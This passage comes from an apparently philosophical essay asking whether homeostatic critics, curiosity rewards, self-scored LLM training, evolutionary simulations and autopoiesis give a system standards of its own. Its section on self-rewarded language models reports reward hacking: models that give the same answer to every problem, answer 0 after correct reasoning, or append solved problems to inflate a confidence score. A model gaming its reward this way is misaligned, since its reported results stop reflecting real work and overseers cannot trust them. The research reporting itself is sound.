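They also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing, provided that the animal discounts later rewards. Suppose two animals start at energy level 60 and reach 100 three steps later. One passes through 80 and then stays at 100, while the other sinks to 40 before it climbs to 80 and 100. Without discounting, both earn 1,600 in total, because the animal that sank to 40 gains back on the way up everything it lost on the way down. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 of the one before, the totals become 1,560 and 1,204. In general, for paths that end at the set point,

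total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start and both totals are discounted by γ. The path with the most reward is therefore the path with the least drive.

Stability in this sense doesn't guarantee survival. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at each of 1,500 steps. On average the agents reached the set point, and none was ever more than 61 units away. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of how animals avoid deadly states they have never experienced. But the simulation had no deadly level, and if a distance of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died.

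### What the internal critic actually rewards

Digestion is slow, yet dopamine cells respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the critic uses taste and smell to estimate what food or water will do for the body. They use this to explain a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of the other. Only the animals that could taste the water began using the yellow key. Water delivered to the stomach still relieved thirst, since animals took the same total amount by either route before they stopped.

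The same supposition explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Reward follows the critic's estimate, and the estimate can be wrong. So even a critic that evolved because it kept bodies in balance can reward something that doesn't benefit the body.

To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for very tasty food. In the energy example, a bonus of 400 on each portion of 20 units produces the same rewards as having no bonus but either a set point of 110 or a critic that reads the animal's energy level as 10 units too low. Portions of a different size would distinguish the bonus from the other two explanations. But no record of rewards could distinguish the higher set point from the faulty reading, because the two give identical rewards for every portion. A physiologist would have to examine the critic to find out whether its set point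 is higher or its reading is faulty.

A good theory also has to explain how need can affect behaviour before any reward arrives. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. Those then tested when they were not hungry ran more slowly at once, before they could have experienced the food as less rewarding. A learner that had stored one fixed value for running would have slowed down only after some less rewarding meals. Keramati and Gutkin sketch a learner that could slow down immediately, because it predicts the food and calculates the reward from its present state.

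Animals also act before any need exists. Ethanol lowers a rat's temperature, but if a signal precedes each injection, the drop largely disappears over eight days. When experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, could not explain this, because a rat that warms up in advance moves away from its set point. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward for warming up comes later, when the ethanol takes effect and the rat's temperature falls less than it otherwise would.

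The theory covers only rewards that have a matching bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that it doesn't yet extend to company or novelty, and that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their offspring. Exploration is particularly hard for it to explain, because hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space when they could eat.

### Who chose the critic?

Finding the critic inside the body does not seem to settle whose standard it applies. The rat did not choose its set points, which Keramati and Gutkin describe as free parameters of an evolutionary process. For artificial agents, Sorg and colleagues write that "there is always an agent designer with his or her own goals". On this objection, the rat's critic applies a standard that came from outside the rat, just as scoring code copied onto the mat robot's computer applies its designers' standard.

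The objection assumes that the critic's standard came from outside the system, and that a standard belongs to whatever it came from. The first assumption is hard to deny, and it may hold even for a machine that changes its own reward function. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts an agent's reward function from experience during its lifetime, but the adjustments serve the designer's goals.

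People didn't choose to like sweetness or to find cold unpleasant. If a standard had to originate inside a system to be its own, no living thing would have its own standards, and having them would no longer distinguish a rat from a robot. Someone could accept that result, but they would need another way to describe the difference between an animal that evaluates food and a classifier that needs people to supply the labels. Natural selection is also only loosely comparable to a designer, since it has no goals and assigns no score.

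The body may not have a set point at all. Some physiologists hold that its usual weight is just the level at which opposing processes balance, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the same mathematics describes both cases. Their predictions therefore don't depend on which account is right, but it remains unclear whether the body contains a set point or only behaves as if it did.

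A better reply to the regress is that where a standard came from and where it operates now are separate questions. Another experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates this difference. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and fitness again counted meals. The boxes contained food only in the second half of its life, so fitness was zero for the first 10,000 steps whatever the agent did. The best reward function still treated some states as better than others during that time. A hungry agent normally lost 0.05 at each step, but only 0.01 when it had a box half open. It therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and when food appeared it began eating at close to its full rate. An agent with a fitness-based reward had to learn at that point that boxes were worth opening.

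Fitness explains why the agent had this reward function, since the researchers chose it for the meals it would eventually bring. During those first 10,000 steps, however, learning depended on the reward function and not on fitness, so the agent would have learned the same way even if the researchers had lost interest in meals halfway through. The origin of a reward can also differ from its present effect in a living animal. A rat's taste for sweetness may have evolved because sweet foods contained energy, but it now leads the rat to drink saccharin solution, which contains none.

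This answers the claim that an internal critic merely passes on the standard of whatever selected it, but it doesn't show that the critic's standard is the system's own. To see why, suppose the mat robot's designers install a critic that reads the battery gauge, with a set point of 100 and the squared-distance rule. Charging now earns reward, and the robot learns to visit the post. Like the rat's critic, this one is inside the body but outside the learner.

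But the designers could just as easily choose a set point of 0. The robot would then learn to run its battery flat, which would not destroy it. A rat whose critic had a set point of 45°C for body temperature would try to reach that temperature. Keramati and Gutkin note that an organism cannot recover from it, so the rat would die and its critic would stop working.

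## Systems that score their own outputs

Rewards for reaching mats and for charging both refer to something in the world that the designers chose. Other reward rules have no such target and score a system by the errors in its own predictions, its confidence, or how well its answers agree with one another. If any training signal could be a system's own standard, these look like better candidates.

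### Curiosity

Suppose the mat robot's designers stop giving points for mats and install a second network, which predicts the next camera picture from the current one and the robot's move. The reward is now the size of the prediction error,

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

where s′ is the picture the camera takes after move a in situation s, and f(s, a) is the predicted picture. This is the simplest form of artificial curiosity. At first everything in the room earns reward. As the predictions for the mat improve, the mat earns less, and the robot does better in corners it has rarely visited. It explores the room although the reward doesn't mention exploring.

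Now suppose the lamp flickers at random between lit (1) and dark (0). No prediction can bring the average error below 0.5. Everything else in the room eventually becomes predictable and stops producing reward, so the robot stays in front of the lamp. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls this noise-staring and describes two ways to avoid it. The designers can reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error after the network has learned from the latest picture. The lamp then produces no reward on average, because the network can't get better at predicting it. Alternatively, they can have the network predict only the features of the picture that the robot's own moves affect.

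Related rewards fail in other ways. Information gain rewards an agent for how much it learns about the state of the world from each observation. An agent with a fair die can collect the same reward forever, because with each throw it learns which of six faces is up. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. On open floor, where four moves lead to four different squares, it is 2 bits. A dial that the agent could turn to any of 16 positions in one move would offer 4 bits, so the agent would stay and turn the dial. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Another method gives the agent a random code at the start of each run and rewards it when a second network can work out the code from the agent's position. The agent can earn this reward by moving a short distance from the start, in a different direction for each code.

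Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can stop it from camping, and proposes changing its environment instead. Each action would use up energy, and an agent low on energy would move more weakly and erratically. It would then have less control over what happens next, so an agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to look for food, even though food earned no reward. Belikov proposes experiments to test this but has not yet run them.

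### Reward from a model's own confidence

When developers train a language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, a program usually compares its final answer with the correct one. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced this comparison with a measure of the model's confidence, called self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, averaged over the answer:

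self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token, U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 split gives 0, a 90/10 split about 0.51 and a 99/1 split about 1.61. The value is the same whichever token is correct.

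In training, the model writes seven solutions to each problem. The program computes the self-certainty of each, subtracts the average of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights to make the more confident solutions more likely and the others less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers to the same problems.

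| Test | Before training | Trained on confidence | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

The copy trained on the confidence reward did nearly as well on mathematics and better on code, which neither copy had practised. Some of the gain came from learning to answer in a usable form. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It could probably already do much of the arithmetic, rather than learning it all from its own confidence.

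### Reward from agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model answers each question 64 times, and a short program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. The model trains on 32 of the 64 answers, and the votes change as the model does.

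Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of each test, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 problems from MATH. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from another family, rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. These scores measure how well a model does on questions it has trained on, which is easier than doing well on new ones, although Zuo and colleagues also found gains on tests they had not used for training.

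To see what a vote can do, take a question with two possible answers and a model that answers it five times. If each answer is right with probability 0.6, at least three of the five are right with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives the vote only a 0.32 chance of being right. If each round of training made the model exactly as accurate as its last vote, a model that started at 60% would rise to 68%, 81% and 95%, and one that started at 40% would fall to 32%, 19% and 5%. Real training moves accuracy in the same directions but in much smaller steps. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, the reward raises accuracy when the model starts above one half and lowers it when the model starts below.

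With more possible answers, the right one only needs to be the most common. If a model is right 20% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, its most common answer will usually be correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this kind of reward pushes the probability of the answer that was already most likely towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

That makes it surprising that the method works on questions as hard as AIME's. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right on only 37% of them, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12 and five samples give 7, 7, 3, 9 and 20. The vote wrongly picks 7, but the program still correctly gives a reward of 0 to the samples with 3, 9 and 20.

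The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because the only rewarded answer in this example is wrong, and training makes it more likely. A better explanation has to involve other questions. If training only reinforced the most common answer to each question, a model's accuracy could not exceed that of its original votes. On a set of easier competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that level, so what it learned from some questions must have changed its answers to others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise found that training could reinforce an error on one problem and still correct the model's answer to another.

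### How such training goes wrong

Learning that carries over between questions can also do harm. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At first, the model's accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as that of a copy trained on correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the copy's final score, and then collapsed. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By the end, the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

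Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under the reward, because the reward is for agreement and a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case from majority-vote training on science questions. After 846 steps, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward because every other sampled answer was also 0. The model could still solve the problems, but after training its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning.

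Confidence rewards can fail too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and two similar measures on three Qwen models, using the same 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below where it had started. They also separated right answers from right format. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-3B began with 291 right answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it had 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. Its score had gone up although it was solving no more problems. After 40 steps the breakdown by format gives 261 right answers. (The text of the paper gives 235, which appears to be the number of wrong ones.)

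Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Models often change course at words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to come at points where many continuations are likely. Rewarding confidence discourages such points. As training went on, these words became rarer and the models increasingly stuck with their first idea.

Zhao and colleagues reported stable training with the same measure and base model and almost the same settings, so the two papers don't fully agree. Zhao and colleagues did see training fail when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. This stopped when the scoring model changed along with the model in training.

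With majority votes, Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite. Training was stable when the original model voted once on every problem and the program kept those answers as fixed labels, and it collapsed when the votes changed. The results probably differ because a frozen confidence scorer still scores any new text the model produces, including padding, while a fixed label accepts only one answer to each problem.

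### When it holds up

Results from 2026 suggest that what matters most is whether the model's early leanings are right and how strongly training on one problem affects the rest. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found the same rise and fall with every reward of this type that it tested, and concluded that success depends on whether the model is initially confident about the answers it gets right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* warns that this condition often doesn't hold on hard material, since it found that voting without any training lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. That fits the slight fall on GPQA.

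*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to the influence of problems on one another, and finds it more likely with a larger training set and a less confident starting model. Models that began confident never collapsed, even in much longer runs. This helps to explain why Zuo and colleagues had good results with small tests while Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on DAPO. With only 30 questions, a model soon settles on one answer to each. All its samples for a question then earn the same reward, so no reward differs from the average and the weights stop changing. With thousands of fresh problems, the samples keep disagreeing, and a model can end the disagreement by giving every problem the same answer. But a model that starts out confident can be wrong, and it would then stay wrong without collapsing. It may also have little to gain. Zhang and colleagues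 found hardly any improvement in models whose instruction tuning had made them more confident, though Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained extensively in mathematics, kept improving.

Several remedies restore an outside check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) stabilised majority-vote training by removing the wrong labels, but identifying those labels requires the correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check popular answers. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing the model on a labelled 1% of DAPO. They also delayed the collapse without any labels, by training only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers were most consistent. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on correct answers to all of DAPO. They suspect that on hard problems a model can learn to give consistent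 answers more easily than correct ones.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats the question of when training a model on its own scores works as still open, and proposes that it depends on whether the errors in a whole batch of votes push the weights in a common direction. Most of the experiments use Qwen models, some of which improve even on random rewards, so part of the gains may have little to do with confidence or agreement.

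### Whose standard is it?

Developers can also have a language model judge replies against written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares two replies to a request against a principle, such as that the less harmful reply is better, and picks one. Its choices train a reward model, which then scores replies during reinforcement learning. The model evaluates the replies, but the developer wrote the standard. If the developer swapped the principle for one that favours short replies, the same model would pick different replies. No principle can list every harmful reply, so when the principles don't settle a case, the choice depends on what the model has learned to associate with the word "harmful".

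A system can be scored on confidence and agreement without a document, but a designer still chose to reward them. Adding a minus sign to Zhao and colleagues' program would have made it reward doubt instead. The model does supply the answer that the rule ends up favouring, so two models that lean in opposite directions on a question could go through identical training and finish with opposite answers.

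The designers could train the mat robot the same way, by letting it make five runs and giving a point to each run that ended in the corner it reached most often. A robot with a slight tendency to drive north would soon drive north every time. Its initial tendency would determine which corner was rewarded, but the designers would have chosen the rule. It seems more natural to call the result a strengthened habit than a standard of the robot's own.

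The designers' choice of rule can't fully explain this, because the rat didn't choose its critic either. A bigger difference is how much control the learner has over what counts as success. The rat can't decide to find sawdust rewarding, but a model rewarded for agreement can change which answer is "correct" by changing the answers it gives. Once it answers 0 to everything, 0 is always correct. Fixed labels prevent this because the model can't change them.

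A curiosity rule rewards a robot for finding things it can't yet predict. The robot can't change this reward at will, because it depends on what its network has learned so far and on how the room behaves. Once the robot has learned to predict a mat, for example, it has to find something else to surprise it. But if the designers deleted the rule, the robot would keep running as before and lose nothing it needed.

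## Evolution without a fitness function

Someone had to write the rules that reward curiosity, confidence and agreement. A population of systems that copy themselves can adapt without such rules, because those that leave more copies become more common.

### Scored and unscored populations

If the mat robot's designers bred new robots from the highest-scoring ones, they would be using a genetic algorithm. The score replaces everything that would determine births and deaths in nature. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* compares the score to a narrator who reports how many characters were born and died in a play whose action happens offstage.

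Suppose the designers instead leave a hundred robots in a large hall with some charging posts and a stock of blank robots. Whenever a robot has a full battery, it copies its weights onto a blank robot, with small random changes. When a robot's battery runs out, a program erases its weights and returns the robot to the stock. Nobody awards points, but robots that find the posts leave copies and the others disappear, so later generations get better at finding posts.

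In the late 1980s the physicist Norman Packard called these two processes extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) defines the terms: extrinsic adaptation has an explicitly specified goal, and intrinsic adaptation lacks one. They add that in the intrinsic case a feature can be good or bad depending on the surrounding population, which keeps changing.

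### Fitness as a relation

The hawk-dove game, a standard model in biology, shows how this works. Suppose two robots reach a charging post at the same moment. A hawk always fights for the post. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. The post is worth 2 and an injury costs 4, both counted as changes in the number of copies a robot can expect to leave. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. A hawk that meets a dove gains 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. If hawks are a share p of the population, the averages are

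hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

With 10% hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 1.7 and a dove's is 0.9. With 90% hawks, the averages are −0.7 and 0.1. The ranking reverses at 50% hawks, where both types average 0.5. Whether a hawk is fitter than a dove therefore depends on the proportion of hawks, and no fixed score for each type could reproduce this reversal.

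This kind of selection doesn't have to raise the average payoff either. The robots' average is 1 − 2p², where p is the share of hawks. A population of only doves averages 1, but a single hawk among them earns almost 2. Hawks spread as long as they earn more than doves, until they make up half the population and the average has fallen to 0.5.

### Programs that copy themselves

Much of the later work goes back to Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray published in 1991. Ray argues in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that selection by criteria fixed in advance can never be as creative as natural selection. He wrote one 80-instruction program by hand that only copies itself, and put it into a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program gets short turns on a processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts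 deleting programs, mostly those that are old or have caused many errors. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A program can write only in its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run any other program's instructions.

In some runs, a single flipped bit made a program measure its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying instructions. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but they could beside one of the original programs, because they ran its copying instructions. When Ray ran one of these parasites with the original program, the two types settled into a stable cycle in which both survived. Placed between two programs of a resistant 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Its fitness, like the hawk's, depended on its neighbours.

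Some later programs captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Shorter programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar ones, and cheats as short as 27 instructions invaded these groups. After a separate run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program using a technique that human programmers also use. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it spent less of its time checking whether it had finished.

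Tierra started with a working replicator. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether one could arise from random data. They filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two randomly chosen strings, ran the result as one program in which either half could overwrite the other, then split it and put both halves back. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds.

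About as many runs succeeded with random mutation switched off as with it on, and in a separate test only 3 runs in 1,000 succeeded within 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, not through lucky starting strings or mutations. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, casts doubt on this. The 2024 team could detect replicators only after the replicators had taken over, but *BFF* describes a test that can identify a single one. The test lets a program copy itself for five generations beside random neighbours, in several parallel lines, and checks how many bytes the final copies have in common.

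With the usual interactions, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing strings at random, with every byte equally likely, took 29 million. When each byte had an even chance of being an instruction, random drawing took only 450,000. *Self-replication and Computational Universality (2025)* notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search, in the language Lisp. Knierim and colleagues still found that replicators needed interaction in order to spread, because a program needs another program to copy itself onto. The first replicator can therefore arise by chance, but adaptation begins only once copies compete for space.

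### Rewards that evolve

The programs in these simulations don't learn during their lifetimes. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated agents that do, and made the reward function itself something that agents inherit. The reward at each step is

r = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (strength of movement)

where w₁ and w₂ are numbers that an agent gets from its parent with small random changes. Each agent is born with a random network and learns, by reinforcement learning, to earn more of its own reward. It gains one unit of energy from each piece of food and loses energy as time passes and when it moves. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child, to which it passes 40% of its energy. An agent with little energy, or a very old one, is more likely to die. Singh and colleagues had also searched for good reward functions, but they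 used a fitness function to rank them. Here only births and deaths determined which ones lasted.

The first 50 agents had weights near zero, so eating gave them almost no reward. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight, w₁, was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, as expected, since moving uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving makes newborn agents explore before they have found any food. When the food moved periodically from one corner to another, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world with denser food, the food weight stayed only slightly above zero, probably because agents found enough to eat without a strong reward for eating.

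Another version added poisonous food, and agents lost energy when they ate it (0.4 units in one part of the paper, 0.6 in another). Agents could tell it apart from normal food, but in most runs they still evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food. When such an agent eats poison, it succeeds by its own reward function but loses energy.

### A minimum to pass or a quantity to maximise

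A reward for poison can persist if the agents that have it still live long enough to reproduce. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, generalizes this point by distinguishing an objective from a minimal criterion, such as surviving to reproductive age. An objective ranks all the candidates, and its gradient can show how to improve each one, whereas a minimal criterion only separates those that pass from those that fail and produces no error to correct.

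They see this as a way round the reward hypothesis, which requires a single number to represent everything that matters. A bird has to fly, see and hear well enough to breed, but the value of its hearing never has to be expressed in units of flight. They also point to algorithms that apply the idea, some of which limit competition to candidates that behave similarly, so that a new type of behaviour doesn't disappear just because it starts out worse than an established one.

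The contrast seems too sharp as an account of natural selection in general. Suppose two lines of robots in the hall both pass the minimum, but one doubles every generation while the other grows by half. If each line starts with one robot, after ten generations the first will have 1,024 robots and the second about 58. If the hall holds only a hundred robots, the second line will have about five of the places, and soon none. When room is limited, passing the minimum is not enough to survive, and selection between these two lines works much like maximisation. Hamidi and Deacon are more convincing when they say that evolution has no known objective to aim at. Even the hawks and doves compete to leave more copies, yet no overall quantity increases.

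### Does the designer still choose what is fit?

Some would say that Ray chose the fitness function by choosing how the simulated world works. He could set how much processor time each program received. Equal time favoured short programs, which finish copying sooner, and small parasites multiplied under settings of this kind. When he set the time to favour long programs, programs grew longer, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Kanagawa and Doya adjusted their agents' metabolism until populations reliably survived. In trials where basic energy use was 50% higher, 30% of populations died out, and when movement used twice as much energy, all of them did. The programming language also affects whether replicators arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. Replicators they had written by hand spread quickly in it, but none ever arose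 from random strings.

The hawk-dove game shows how powerful such choices can be. If the designers raise the value of the post from 2 to 6 and leave the cost of injury at 4, hawks average 6 − 5p and doves 3 − 3p. Hawks now do better at every value of p, so the doves disappear. Designers could even reintroduce a score by making it physically impossible for a robot to copy itself anywhere but on the mat. Avida, a system similar to Tierra, comes close to this by giving programs extra running time when they perform calculations they don't need for copying.

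But a designer can influence which candidates succeed without setting a criterion for success. The designer of an ordinary genetic algorithm decides in advance what makes one candidate better than another. Ray had not designed any parasites, and he could not have said whether the 45-instruction parasite was fit without knowing what else was in the memory. Kanagawa and Doya chose energy costs that would keep populations alive, and were surprised when rewards for poison evolved. The objection is strongest where designers choose the physics to get a particular behaviour, as with the mat. The difference between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation is therefore one of degree, and a simulation can be closer to one or the other even if nobody wrote a fitness function.

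### Is survival a standard?

No evaluator applies a criterion to the robots in the hall. Some copy themselves and some don't. If nothing there is trying to survive, it is hard to see why a robot whose battery runs out has failed rather than merely stopped. Similarly, granite outlasts sandstone, but it hasn't succeeded at anything.

Bedau and Packard reply that behaviour is goal-directed if it occurs because of its benefits, whether or not anything is aware of a goal. Their simulated bugs live on a grid with scattered food. Each bug inherits a table of 1,024 entries, one for every pattern of food it can detect nearby, and each entry sets how far and in which direction the bug moves. If bugs go on using an entry for many generations, it must usually bring in more food than the movement uses up. That benefit explains why later bugs still have the entry, whereas the existence of granite has no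 similar explanation.

This reply does distinguish the bug from the rock, but it shows only that the bug's movements have an acquired function, like that of a heart, not that the bug pursues anything. A bug makes the same move in response to the same pattern even when the move no longer helps. "Benefit" here also means little more than helping bugs survive and reproduce, so the reply depends on the assumption that surviving and reproducing count as success.

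Kanagawa and Doya's agents have a better claim to a standard, though it is their reward function rather than survival. Each agent's reward function evaluates what the agent does and changes how it behaves. Kanagawa and Doya chose the two quantities the function could reward, eating and moving, but nobody chose the weights. The preference for food came from births and deaths, as a rat's presumably did.

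Hamidi and Deacon accept that evolution supplies reward functions but deny that it explains agency. They argue that evolution has no aims of its own, and that the theory of evolution can't explain how things maintain and copy themselves because it assumes such things already exist. DNA, for instance, is inert without a system that reads it. They want a theory of agency to start from metabolism, the process by which an organism keeps taking in energy and materials and so stays away from equilibrium, which would mean death. They think such a theory is necessary but not sufficient to explain human agency.

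The simulations leave out the work an organism does to stay intact. Tierra's programs copy themselves, but the virtual computer runs them and holds them in memory, and they do nothing to maintain themselves. After the reaper kills a program, its instructions remain in place until another program overwrites them. An agent in Kanagawa and Doya's world doesn't fall apart when its energy is low either. At each step, the simulation calculates a probability of death from the agent's energy and age, then draws a random number to decide whether to remove it.

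## Whether staying alive gives a system goals of its own

The proteins in a bacterium constantly break down, and the bacterium keeps making new ones. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by this kind of self-production, which they called autopoiesis. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network and set it apart from its surroundings as a unit. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, which holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs.

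Such a system is precarious, meaning that it stops existing if it stops working, whereas a stone can last for centuries without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work Weber and Varela combine with Maturana's, pointed out that a living body never consists of the same matter for long. Its form lasts, but only as long as the body keeps replacing that matter.

Jonas, then Weber and Varela, and then the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo in a 2005 paper, drew a conclusion about goals from these facts. Their argument has roughly four steps:

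1. A living system's own activity keeps it in existence.
2. That activity can fail, and if it does, the system ceases to exist.
3. Some conditions are therefore good for the system and others bad for it.
4. The system therefore has a standard of success that no evaluator supplied.

Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium because the bacterium uses it to keep making itself. Weber and Varela direct the argument against biologists' habit of describing organisms "as if" they had purposes while assuming that only mechanism is real. They trace this habit to a narrow reading of Immanuel Kant. They also claim that even the simplest organism has a subjective point of view, which someone could doubt while accepting the four steps.

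### Flames also keep themselves going

A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out. If this kind of self-maintenance gives a bacterium a standard of success, it seems to give a flame one too, yet hardly anyone thinks a flame has one. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object to theories that credit a system with agency merely because it persists or returns to a stable state, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all do that.

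Defenders reply that a cell makes the parts that keep it alive, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, require a self-maintaining system to have different parts that depend on one another, a property they call closure. A flame has no organs, but in an animal the kidneys filter the blood that the heart pumps, and neither organ would last without the body that both help to maintain.

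This does separate the bacterium from the flame, but the argument so far doesn't rely on that difference. A dying flame is also failing to maintain itself, even though it has no organs. To exclude the flame, a defender has to add that things can be good or bad only for a system whose parts depend on one another, because only such a system is enough of a unit. That may be right, but self-maintenance alone doesn't establish it.

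### Dying by degrees

Autopoiesis alone cannot account for illness, because a network either produces itself or it doesn't. A starving bacterium with an hour to live is exactly as autopoietic as a well-fed one, and once its self-production has failed, the bacterium no longer exists and so can't be in a bad state.

Di Paolo answered by adding a further condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When it gets close enough to the limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that bring it closer to that limit from changes that move it away, and it acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. A bacterium is adaptive in this sense if it swims elsewhere when its sugar runs low, but not if it merely tolerates hunger well.

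Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, accept the idea but find the definition hard to measure, because it doesn't fix how close is "close enough". They also object that some modellers draw the limits of survival by hand, as a box on a chart of food and water levels, and study how a creature stays inside it, while others derive the limits from a simulated metabolism but leave out behaviour. They want a single model that derives the limits from metabolism and includes behaviour. From the philosopher Georges Canguilhem they take a distinction between establishing a norm, which a metabolism does by needing certain conditions, and following it, which behaviour may or may not do.

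Their simulated metabolism has only two quantities. A is the concentration of all the chemicals that make up the metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A can turn one unit of food into a third unit of A, and the reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile A decays into waste. With their constants filled in, A changes at the rate

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

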